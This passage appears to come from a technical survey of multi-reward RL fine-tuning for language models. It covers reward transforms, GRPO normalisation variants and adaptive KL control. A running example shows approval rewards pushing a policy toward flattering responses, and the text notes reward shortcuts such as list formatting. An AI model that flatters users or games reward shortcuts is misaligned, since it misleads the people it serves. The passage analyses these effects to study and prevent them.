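When group B supplied only one eleventh of the data, the single-reward models served it worse than the base model did. In the first pair, the single reward model predicted group B's choices correctly 42% of the time, so much of the failure came before reinforcement learning began. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

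Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences. Their results support learning a separate reward for each group. But they didn't compare their method with a weighted sum of the two group rewards, and by the minimax argument, a sum with the right weights would have the same ideal optimum. That argument requires a set of policies that is closed under mixing, and the set a single network can represent may not be.

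### Adding logarithms to require every property

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the policy they want and work back to the reward. They call a response good on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's reward. They want the policy to favour responses in proportion to the probability that they are good on every property. If the judgements on different properties are independent once the response is fixed, that probability is a product, and the reward is the sum of its logarithms:

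R(x,y) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i,ref(x))

With β = 1, the optimal policy is then the reference policy conditioned on the response being good in every respect. In general, it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_i σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i,ref(x))^(1/β)

The local weight of a term is σ(r_i,ref − r_i), which is close to 1 when r_i is far below the reference response's score, 0.5 when the two are equal, and close to 0 when r_i is far above it. Each term contributes at most zero to the reward, and its contribution has no lower bound.

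Two examples from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect at β = 1. In the first, people prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The raw reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. In the second example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. The raw sums are equal, but the transformed sum multiplies the odds in favour of the balanced response by 1.8.

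Their experiments trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both properties, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum did better at low divergence and much better at high divergence. It also did better when, instead of training the model, they picked the best of up to 191 samples, which suggests that the gain didn't depend on the training algorithm.

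The measure of success favours the transformed sum, though, because both require the two properties at once. The judge was also trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it may share some of their errors. In single-reward experiments, which provide more independent evidence, the transformed reward reduced two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

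The choice of reference level was essential. Using zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward, as expected, because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Subtracting the reference without taking the logarithm had no effect, which is consistent with the closed form.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar shape from economics. The Inada conditions describe goods that are extremely valuable when scarce and add less and less as a person gets more. The best version found in the paper leaves helpfulness unchanged and transforms the harmlessness score h to 2h when h ≤ 0 and to log(1 + h) when h > 0. Above 0, harmlessness therefore contributes a factor of (1 + h)^(1/β) to the optimal policy, which grows much more slowly than the usual exp(h/β).

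They trained Gemma 2B with this reward and with an ordinary sum. In harmlessness comparisons, a larger Gemma model preferred the transformed version in 75% of the cases that weren't ties. Counting ties as half gives 61%, so more than half the comparisons must have been ties. Helpfulness was about the same, at 52%. The sum had equal weights, whereas the transformation doubles the weight on harmlessness below the threshold, so a sum with more weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain. Removing only the flattening above the threshold made little difference, so the steeper slope below it probably mattered more.

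### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product in the safety training of GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores how well the response follows the safety policy from 0 to 1, and the final reward is

R = helpfulness × safety

A response with a serious violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. Borderline violations get intermediate safety scores, which helpfulness can still compensate for. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, more than a completely safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4.

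A serious violation also earns at least as much reward as a safe but useless answer. If β were 0.1, the reward would multiply the odds of a safe answer over a serious violation by about 8,100 when the safe answer's helpfulness is 0.9, but by only 2.7 when it is 0.1. The definition of helpfulness therefore matters. Yuan and colleagues also count indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives, so a good refusal can earn a high reward. Adding the logarithms of the two scores would rule out serious violations, because the optimal policy would give them zero probability.

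OpenAI compared a model trained this way with an otherwise similar model trained either to comply or to refuse. The new model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. On clearly malicious requests, the two were similarly safe, but the new model's safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

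These results favour the whole approach, but they can't show whether multiplying the two scores was better than adding them, because the new model had also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, including partial answers and refusals with alternatives. Testing that would require training the same model on the same examples with the scores added instead.

### Noise at thresholds and missing signals

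A gate's threshold can turn a tiny error in a score into the full difference in reward between passing and failing. Suppose the quality score in the feedback example underrates the mixed response by 0.11, giving it 0.49 instead of 0.6. With the gate, the probability of the mixed response falls from 76% to 10%, because its reward drops from 0.7 to −1. The same error lowers the probability from 47% to 45% with the equal average, and from 69% to 64% with the minimum, which never changes by more than the largest error in its terms.

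This calculation assumes that the scorer makes the same error each time it scores the response. If the error is instead random each time, the optimal policy depends only on the average reward, and averaging turns the sharp threshold into a gradual slope. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 in the quality score, the mixed response keeps a probability of 53%. A trained reward model usually gives the same score to the same text, so its errors don't average out this way. A developer could reduce the problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a slope about as wide as the scorer's typical error.

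Strict rules can also leave training with nothing to learn from. Suppose an answer must pass ten independent checks, and the reference policy passes each one half the time, so it passes all ten in one of every 1,024 attempts on average. If passing all ten earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 passes all ten 96% of the time. But a training run that draws 16 responses to each prompt would at first produce no success on 98% of the prompts. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so those prompts would provide no reward signal. Rewarding the share of checks passed solves this problem, but it again lets a pass on one check make up for a failure on another.

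### Ranking responses without a total score

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) avoids choosing between these two rewards. Its method, POLPO, ranks one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 ranks above one that passes only test 1, but neither ranks above or below a program that passes only test 3.

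POLPO gives each response the score β log(π/π_ref), as in direct preference optimisation. A standard model of rankings turns these scores into a probability for every complete ordering of the group. Training then raises the total probability of the orderings that agree with the known comparisons. For the three programs, this total depends only on the scores of the two that POLPO can compare.

The main test was a small synthetic task in which a policy fills in a program that must give the right output for 60 inputs. Yamashita and colleagues counted how many programs the policy had to sample before it had a 90% chance of passing all 60 checks, using five random seeds on each of three versions of the task. POLPO reached that threshold in every run, after roughly 100,000 programs. GRPO with a reward only for complete success never reached it within 512,000 programs. GRPO with the share of checks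 passed as its reward reached it in three, three and one of the five runs on the three versions.

A high average can mislead. On the hardest version, partway through training, the policy rewarded for the share of checks it passed was passing 98% of them on average, but it had a 0.03% chance of handling the input 33, which needs the output for numbers divisible by both 3 and 11. The policy had learned to sacrifice a rare case for many common ones, which a sum allows. POLPO handled the same input 99% of the time.

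On real programming problems, POLPO also did better than training on either reward, though only one benchmark had more than one training run. A variant that ranked programs by their share of passed checks was less reliable than POLPO on the synthetic task, so the benefit didn't come only from replacing GRPO.

Pareto ranking works well when a single response can satisfy every check, but it doesn't help when the terms really conflict. In the feedback example, no response is at least as good as another on both quality and approval, so POLPO would have no comparisons to learn from and the policy wouldn't change.

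In POLPO, the KL coefficient β sets the scale of the scores but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move. When one response always ranks above another, the objective keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows and no finite gap is optimal, so none of the earlier bounds on the shift in odds apply.

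## How reward normalisation changes the weights in training

The effective weight is w_i/β when training uses the rewards as the developer wrote them, but much training code rescales them first. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) rescales them separately for each prompt, so the same nominal weights can have different effects on different prompts.

### Group normalisation step by step

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of G responses from the current policy and gives each one its total reward R, the weighted sum of all the terms. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

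A_j = (R_j − mean(R_1, ..., R_G)) / std(R_1, ..., R_G)

A_j is the advantage of response j. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the responses have the same total reward, every advantage is zero. In recipes that use a KL penalty, it is a separate term in the objective, so the division doesn't affect it.

In the feedback example with a weight of 1 on both quality and approval, a group of two candid responses, one mixed response and one flattering response would have total rewards of 1, 1, 1.3 and 1. The mean is 1.075 and the standard deviation is 0.13. The mixed response therefore gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so a gap of 0.3 in reward becomes 2.3 in advantage.

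Subtracting the mean reward, like any other constant shift, doesn't change the optimum. Dividing by the standard deviation σ does, since the effective weights become w_i/(βσ). The ratio between any two weights stays the same, but all the terms become stronger or weaker relative to β.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that σ² is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the weighted terms. With a weight of 1 on quality and w on approval,

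σ² = Var(q) + 2w Cov(q,a) + w² Var(a)

A new term can therefore strengthen or weaken the existing ones. The table gives the effective weights at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference, for very large groups and β = 0.5.

| Approval weight | σ of total reward | Effective weight of quality | Effective weight of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
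| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Without normalisation, quality would have an effective weight of 2 in every row. Adding approval at a weight of 1 raises the effective weight of quality from 6.4 to 13.6, because the two terms partly cancel and the total reward varies less. At higher weights, approval causes most of the variation, and the effective weight of quality falls. Approval's own effective weight also falls, towards 5.1, so raising its nominal weight further mainly weakens the quality term.

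### Tiny differences and the lost limit

Suppose a developer rewards correct answers with a weight of 1 and a certain style with a weight of 0.01, and each score is either 0 or 1. On a prompt where half the responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is about 0.5, so dividing by σ changes the style weight to about 0.02. On a prompt where all the responses are correct and half have the style, σ is 0.005, and the style weight becomes 2. Style then provides the whole training signal on these easy prompts, though the developer may have intended it only as a tie-breaker.

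The largest possible advantage depends only on the size of the group. The advantages in a group sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one response has advantage A, the others sum to −A, so their squares sum to at least A²/(G − 1). This gives

A² + A²/(G − 1) ≤ G, and therefore A ≤ √(G − 1)

A response reaches this limit when all the others tie below it, whether its reward is higher by 100 points or by 0.01. In a group of 16, its advantage is then 3.9, which is 4.1 above the advantage of each of the others.

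The earlier limit L = wΔ/β therefore no longer applies, because it uses a term's raw range. At β = 0.04, a term with a weight of 1 and a raw range of 0.01 has L = 0.25, so without normalisation it could multiply the odds of a behaviour by at most 1.3. After normalisation, a lead of 4.1 gives 4.1/β ≈ 103, which is effectively no limit. Implementations often add a small constant to the divisor, but this helps only when σ is about as small as the constant.

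### The policy that GRPO converges to

The standard deviation depends on the current policy, so the effective weights change as the policy learns. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the current policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose each round of training finds the exact optimum for the current advantages. The next success probability p′ then satisfies

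log[p′/(1 − p′)] = log[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] + 1/(β √(p(1 − p) + ε))

where p_ref is the reference policy's success probability and ε is a small constant. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, repeating this step leads to a fixed point, a success probability that the step no longer changes, and that it is always higher than p_ref. Two successful responses keep the odds they had under the reference, as in the ordinary closed form.

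This analysis applies to the feedback example when both weights are 1, because the mixed response then has a reward of 1.3 and the other two have 1.0. Normalisation removes the size of the gap, so the mixed response counts as a success and the others as failures. At β = 2, GRPO raises the mixed response's probability from 40% to a fixed point of 66%, whereas the ordinary formula gives 44%. At β = 0.5, the ordinary formula gives 55%, but GRPO has no intermediate fixed point. As the mixed response becomes more common, σ shrinks and the effective weight grows, which makes the response more common still, until it has almost all the probability. In real training this would slow down earlier, because most groups would contain only mixed responses and have advantages of zero.

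Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, also examine the penalty. GRPO uses a sampled estimate of KL(π‖π_ref), but at a policy that further training would leave unchanged, the estimate has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). As in the experiments of GX-Chen and colleagues with that divergence, the solution is not an exponential tilt. For policies that give every response a positive probability, it has the form

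π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the average advantage of response y in groups that the policy itself produces. The denominator has to be positive, so no response can have an average advantage of β or more. If there are only two possible answers and the groups are large, the better answer must have a probability above 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's training library, this is 99.8%, however unlikely the reference made that answer. In the feedback example at β = 0.5, the mixed response gets about 93%.

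With groups of two, the response with the higher reward always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, so only their order matters. Any approval weight strictly between 1 and 2 ranks the mixed response first, the flattering one second and the candid one last, so moving the weight from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't change the training signal.

Vojnovic and Yun find that penalising the true KL(π‖π_ref) and dropping the division by σ together restore the ordinary RLHF optimum. The first change alone restores an exponential tilt, but one that uses the normalised reward, and they give an example in which more than one policy may satisfy the resulting condition. Both analyses assume that the policy can take any form and leave out clipping, so they describe an idealised GRPO rather than a real training run.

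### Noisy rewards

Dividing by σ also gives prompts with tiny reward differences as much influence as prompts with large ones. Suppose a reward model's scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The responses' true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. After normalisation, both prompts have the same total variance, but about 99% of the second prompt's variance is noise. Without the division, the second prompt would have only about 1% of the first one's variance and would do little harm.

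Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, using Llama-3.1-8B and a learned reward model. When they removed the division from GRPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on creative-writing prompts from another test rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The number of distinct answers on a diversity test also rose slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28.

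Li and colleagues' method multiplies quality by a diversity score. Removing the division step of reward normalisation from this method raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 but hardly changed the creative-writing result. For mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, they found that the division made little difference. This fits their explanation, because small differences in an exact score are real.

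### Normalising each term separately

Another way to normalise several rewards is to standardise each term before adding them up. *MO-GRPO*, from September 2025, reweights each term according to its variance. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO can optimise one objective at the expense of the others, and that the reweighting gave better results on simple choice problems, translation and instruction following. In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a similar method at NVIDIA:

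A_j = Σ_i w_i (r_i,j − mean(r_i)) / σ_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of term i within the group. Each nominal weight w_i becomes w_i/σ_i, which changes the ratio between the terms.

Suppose two uncorrelated terms have nominal weights of 1 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. Ordinary group normalisation divides both weights by about 0.5, giving 2 and 0.2. Separate normalisation divides each weight by its own term's standard deviation, giving 2 for both, so a point on the second term counts as much as a point on the first. Dividing the normalised weights by β then gives the effective weights.

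If the code multiplies each score by its weight before standardising it, the weight cancels, and the two terms get weights of 2 and 20 whatever nominal weights the developer chose. GDPO avoids this by applying the weights after standardising each score. It then standardises the combined advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which rescales both terms relative to β but doesn't change the ratio between them.

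When every response in a group gets the full score on a term, that term contributes nothing under either method. A saturated term, which the policy has almost mastered, loses influence this way. But if 15 of 16 responses pass a format check and one fails, separate normalisation gives the failing response −3.9 on that term, the largest possible penalty. At a pass rate of 98%, about 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one failure, so the term still has a strong effect on those groups.

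Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, used the same separate normalisation for a model that identifies plants, cars and other objects in images. They argue that a format reward that saturates early dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward, but subtracting the mean removes any high score that all responses share. Only differences in format reward between responses can compete with the accuracy reward, and separate normalisation makes those differences larger.

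### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO by showing that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. For two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, total rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1). Totals of 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, give the same advantages. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2, so a response that is better on both rewards has a stronger effect.

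This loses information, because in the closed form a two-point lead has twice the effect of a one-point lead. But Liu and colleagues also count it as a loss when responses with equal totals get equal advantages, which is what the developer's weights imply should happen. In one of their examples, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

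The comparison covered three tasks. In tool calling, the model earned rewards for calling external programs correctly and for using the right format. In mathematics, it earned rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. In coding, it earned rewards for passing tests, for running without errors, and for staying within the length limit when all the tests passed. All the results are percentages.

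| Model and test | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME (mathematics) | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
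| DeepSeek-R1-7B, CodeContests (code) | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

On AIME, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO while following the length limit more closely, so it didn't simply trade one reward for the other. The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs, and part of the gain there may come from a change in the rewards' relative weights. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately probably gave format more weight. Running GRPO with a higher format weight would show how much of the gain this explains.

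According to Liu and colleagues, some newer recipes, including DeepSeek-V3.2's, subtract the mean but don't divide by σ. When they tried this in tool calling, accuracy was 29.3% and the format was correct 0% of the time. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the model may have needed the division to learn the format, because it amplifies format differences on prompts where all the responses are equally correct. Amplifying small differences would then help when the format check is exact but hurt when the reward model is noisy, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

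Lowering the length weight for the 7B mathematics model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers that were too long, under either method. The share rose only at 0.25, and not in every case. The response formula could explain this, since almost all the answers were already short enough and the length score therefore varied little. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

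### Weights that change during training

If a nearly mastered term keeps its weight, its remaining differences can outweigh a term that the policy is still learning. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SAW* with four responses. On a saturated term, the first two responses differ from the average by −0.05 and +0.05, which is only noise. Separate normalisation turns these deviations into −1.41 and +1.41. On the other term, the first response is truly better than the rest and gets +1.73, while the others get −0.58. Adding the two terms gives the first response 0.32 and the second 0.84, so the second scores higher because of noise.

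SAW (stage-aware weighting) recomputes each term's weight for every batch, in proportion to the term's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). Terms that still vary a lot relative to their mean get more weight. When SAW is used with GDPO and scores vary about as much within a group as across the batch, the standard deviation roughly cancels, leaving each raw score with a weight of about one over its mean.

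Using the coefficient of variation makes a reward's zero point matter again. A reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.2. Adding 9 to every score leaves the differences between responses unchanged but lowers the coefficient to 0.02, which also lowers the reward's weight. He et al. acknowledge this problem and suggest other ways to set the zero point for learned rewards with no known minimum.

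SAW's gains were small. In tool calling, it raised GRPO's overall accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model. With GDPO, the gains were 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. GDPO without SAW did worse than GRPO on the larger model, at 35.6%, so its advantage is less consistent than it appeared in the original experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. SAW added less than 3% to training time.

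*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts each term's weight according to the term's distance from its maximum. It starts from GDPO and multiplies each nominal weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the term's average score in the batch, scaled from 0 at its minimum to 1 at its maximum, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 0.75, a format term at s = 0.95 keeps 11% of its weight, and a correctness term at s = 0.4 keeps 68%.

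The change can turn a response's advantage from positive to negative. Suppose the two terms have equal nominal weights, and a response scores +1 on format and −0.5 on correctness after normalisation. GDPO gives it a positive advantage of 0.5 before the final rescaling. By the formula that Wang and colleagues derive, the advantage becomes negative once γ exceeds

log(1/0.5) / log(0.6/0.05) = 0.28

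The table compares several methods for training a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and brevity. It gives each method's average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with the standard deviation across two or three training runs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
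| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

The two adaptive methods gave longer answers than GDPO, so part of their gain probably comes from a weaker length reward. Length can't explain the whole gain, because GRPO's answers were almost as long but far less accurate. The difference between the two adaptive methods is small compared with the variation between runs.

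In other mathematics experiments, with one training run per setting, the saturation-aware method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its answers were too long in 10 of the 15. On code, its programs passed more tests than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks, but had more errors on three of the four.

Using this method for a safety term calls for caution, because the weight on safety approaches zero as the policy nears the maximum safety score. The weight rises again if the average score falls, but Wang and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee that the policy keeps what it has learned. A term also keeps more weight than it should if its maximum cannot be reached, for example because some of its labels are wrong.

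### Changing only the divisor

CorrGRPO keeps the developer's ratio between the terms and replaces only the divisor. Hu and colleagues object that terms with large scales dominate σ. In their example with three rewards, the variance of the third makes up 91% of σ², although the strong correlation is between the other two. CorrGRPO therefore divides by the square root of the sum of all entries in the terms' correlation matrix. For two terms with correlation ρ, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ).

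In the feedback example with both weights at 1, quality and approval have a correlation of −0.94 under the reference policy. The divisor is 0.36 instead of 0.15, so both effective weights are 5.6 instead of 13.6. The size of the rewards matters again, as in the closed form. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the advantages ten times as large, whereas GRPO would cancel the change.

Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. At every size, the model trained with CorrGRPO solved a larger share of problems, averaged across four benchmarks, than the models trained with GRPO or GDPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. On the benchmark from the same source as the training problems, it solved 24.1% with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with GRPO, but a smaller share of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO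 (80.7% against 85.5%).

The ratio between the terms is the same as in GRPO, so these gains must come from how strongly each prompt affects training, relative to other prompts and to any KL penalty. Running GRPO with several learning rates and values of β would help show whether the correlations themselves matter.

### Whitening and clipping in PPO

Many implementations of PPO also subtract the mean from the advantages and divide by the standard deviation, which is called whitening. Mroueh cites earlier work that found whitening important for stable training. If the code whitens across a whole batch, it divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so whitening doesn't give extra influence to prompts with small reward differences.

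If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before whitening, dividing by the standard deviation rescales both equally, and the effective weights stay at w_i/β. If the code applies the penalty after whitening, as GRPO does, the division rescales only the reward, which changes the effective weights.

The code can also clip the reward instead of the update. If it caps the total reward rather than a single term, no term can affect the odds between two responses whose totals both exceed the cap. Clipping the normalised score to between −c and c restores a limit, because two responses can then differ by at most 2c/β in the exponent.

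## How adaptive KL controllers change the weights in training

An adaptive KL controller changes β, the denominator of the effective weight w_i/β, whereas reward normalisation changes the numerator. The developer sets a target KL divergence, and the training code raises or lowers β to reach it. Every effective weight changes whenever β does, even though the nominal weights stay fixed.

### The update rule

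Ziegler and colleagues used a controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. At each update, the controller measures the divergence, computes its relative error against the target, and limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

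A KL divergence 10% above the target raises β by 1% per update. The change is capped at 2%, which applies to any error of 20% or more, so doubling β takes at least about 35 updates.

The reward and β determine the divergence at the exact optimum, so the spread in divergence between seeds means that some of those runs were not at their optimum. The controller brings the runs to the same divergence but can leave them with different values of β. Only one value of β gives an optimal policy with the target divergence, so runs that end with different values can't all be optimal.

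*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier rule, which halves β if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5 and doubles β if it is above 1.5 times the target. The divergence is measured between the policies before and after one update, so the rule limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original model. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the best adaptive setting scored 0.74, the best fixed β scored 0.72, and clipping scored 0.82.

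Later code mostly follows Ziegler and colleagues but changes how fast β adjusts. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) replaces the factor of 0.1 with 0.2, so β can change by up to 4% per update. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* has a horizon setting that controls how aggressively β changes, and OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* also takes the number of steps into account. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − KL_target)) and keeps it between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is useful with composite rewards because it guarantees that a term's L never exceeds wΔ/β_min. But once β reaches either bound, the KL divergence can miss its target.

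Adaptive control is now less common. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert describes a return to a small fixed β in recipes that still have a KL penalty. Hugging Face's TRL library removed its adaptive controller after version 0.11.4, and the open-instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05. The training library verl still offers both fixed and adaptive control. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* also supports adaptation, but has it off by default, with a starting β of 0.001.

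### A fixed divergence makes β depend on the reward

In the feedback example, training on quality alone at β = 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.12. Adding approval at a weight of 2 would raise the divergence to 0.33 if β stayed fixed. To keep the divergence at 0.12, a controller has to raise β to 0.96, which lowers the effective weight of quality from 2.0 to 1.05, even though its nominal weight is still 1. The table gives the optimum at a divergence of 0.12 for several approval weights.

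| Approval weight | β | Effective weight of quality | Effective weight of approval | Candid | Mixed | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.47 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

With an approval weight of 2 and β fixed at 0.5, the three probabilities would be 0.12, 0.70 and 0.18. The controller therefore makes flattery slightly less likely and candour more than twice as likely. It also weakens the preference for quality. In the earlier example of two equally pleasing answers, one of which contains an error, the odds in favour of the correct answer fall from 7.4:1 to 2.8:1.

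At an approval weight of 1, the divergence at β = 0.5 would be only 0.04, so the controller instead lowers β to 0.30, which raises the effective weight of quality to 3.3.

Two results from the section on the KL coefficient give the general rule. Raising w_i changes the divergence at the rate Cov(r_i, R)/β², and raising β changes it at the rate −Var(R)/β³. For the divergence to stay constant, the two changes have to cancel, so

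dβ/dw_i = β Cov(r_i, R) / Var(R)

β rises if responses with a high score on term i also tend to have a high total reward, and falls if they tend to have a low one. Including this change in β turns the response formula into

dE[f]/dw_i = [Cov(f, r_i) − Cov(f, R) Cov(r_i, R) / Var(R)] / β

Raising a weight still never lowers the average of its own term. But with the new part of the formula, a trait's average can change even if the trait has no covariance with term i. For example, if two reward terms are uncorrelated and both have positive weights, raising the weight of one lowers the average of the other, which would stay the same with a fixed β.

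For a normally distributed reward, the earlier result KL = σ²/(2β²) gives

β = σ / √(2 KL_target)

where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward under the reference policy. The controller then acts much like reward normalisation, since it divides every weight by σ. In the feedback example, the rewards are far from normal, but the approximation gives 0.63, 0.30, 1.02 and 2.60 for the four values of β, fairly close to those in the table. It also explains why the effective weight of approval falls from 2.1 to 1.6 when its nominal weight doubles, as it did under normalisation.

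Multiplying every weight by ten makes the controller multiply β by ten, so the optimal policy stays the same. This helps when a reward's scale is unknown, but the KL coefficient can also be adjusted without a KL target. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the log-ratio between a teacher after reinforcement learning and the same teacher before it. By the closed form, this log-ratio is the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, plus a constant. The student's developer can't observe the scale of that reward and so can't choose a suitable KL coefficient in advance. The method instead adjusts the coefficient during training according to the sign of the average training signal. If the teacher had a composite reward, the student inherits all its effective weights, divided by the student's coefficient.

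A fixed target does limit how far the weights can move the policy, which a fixed β doesn't. At a divergence of 0.12, the average of any score with a range of 1 can change by at most 0.24 from its value under the reference policy, whatever weights the developer chooses. As the approval weight increases without limit, flattery in the example approaches only 20%, whereas at a fixed β it would approach 100%.

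### One coefficient for every prompt

The controller usually measures the average divergence over a batch and applies one β to every prompt in it. Through β, a new reward term can therefore affect the policy even on prompts where the term gives every response the same score.

Suppose half of the training prompts are the business-plan question and half are a mathematics question with two answers, which the reference gives equal probability. The correct answer scores 1 on quality and the wrong one scores 0, but both get the same approval score. With quality alone at β = 0.5, the policy answers the mathematics question correctly 88% of the time, and the average divergence over the two kinds of prompt is 0.22. Adding approval at a weight of 2 moves the policy further from the reference on the business-plan question, so the controller raises β to 0.66 to keep the average divergence at 0.22. The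 higher β lowers accuracy on the mathematics question to 82%.

This happens even if the policy can fit each prompt independently. If Han and colleagues' training code used adaptive control, this could therefore be one source of the competition they suspected between heart reactions and helpfulness.

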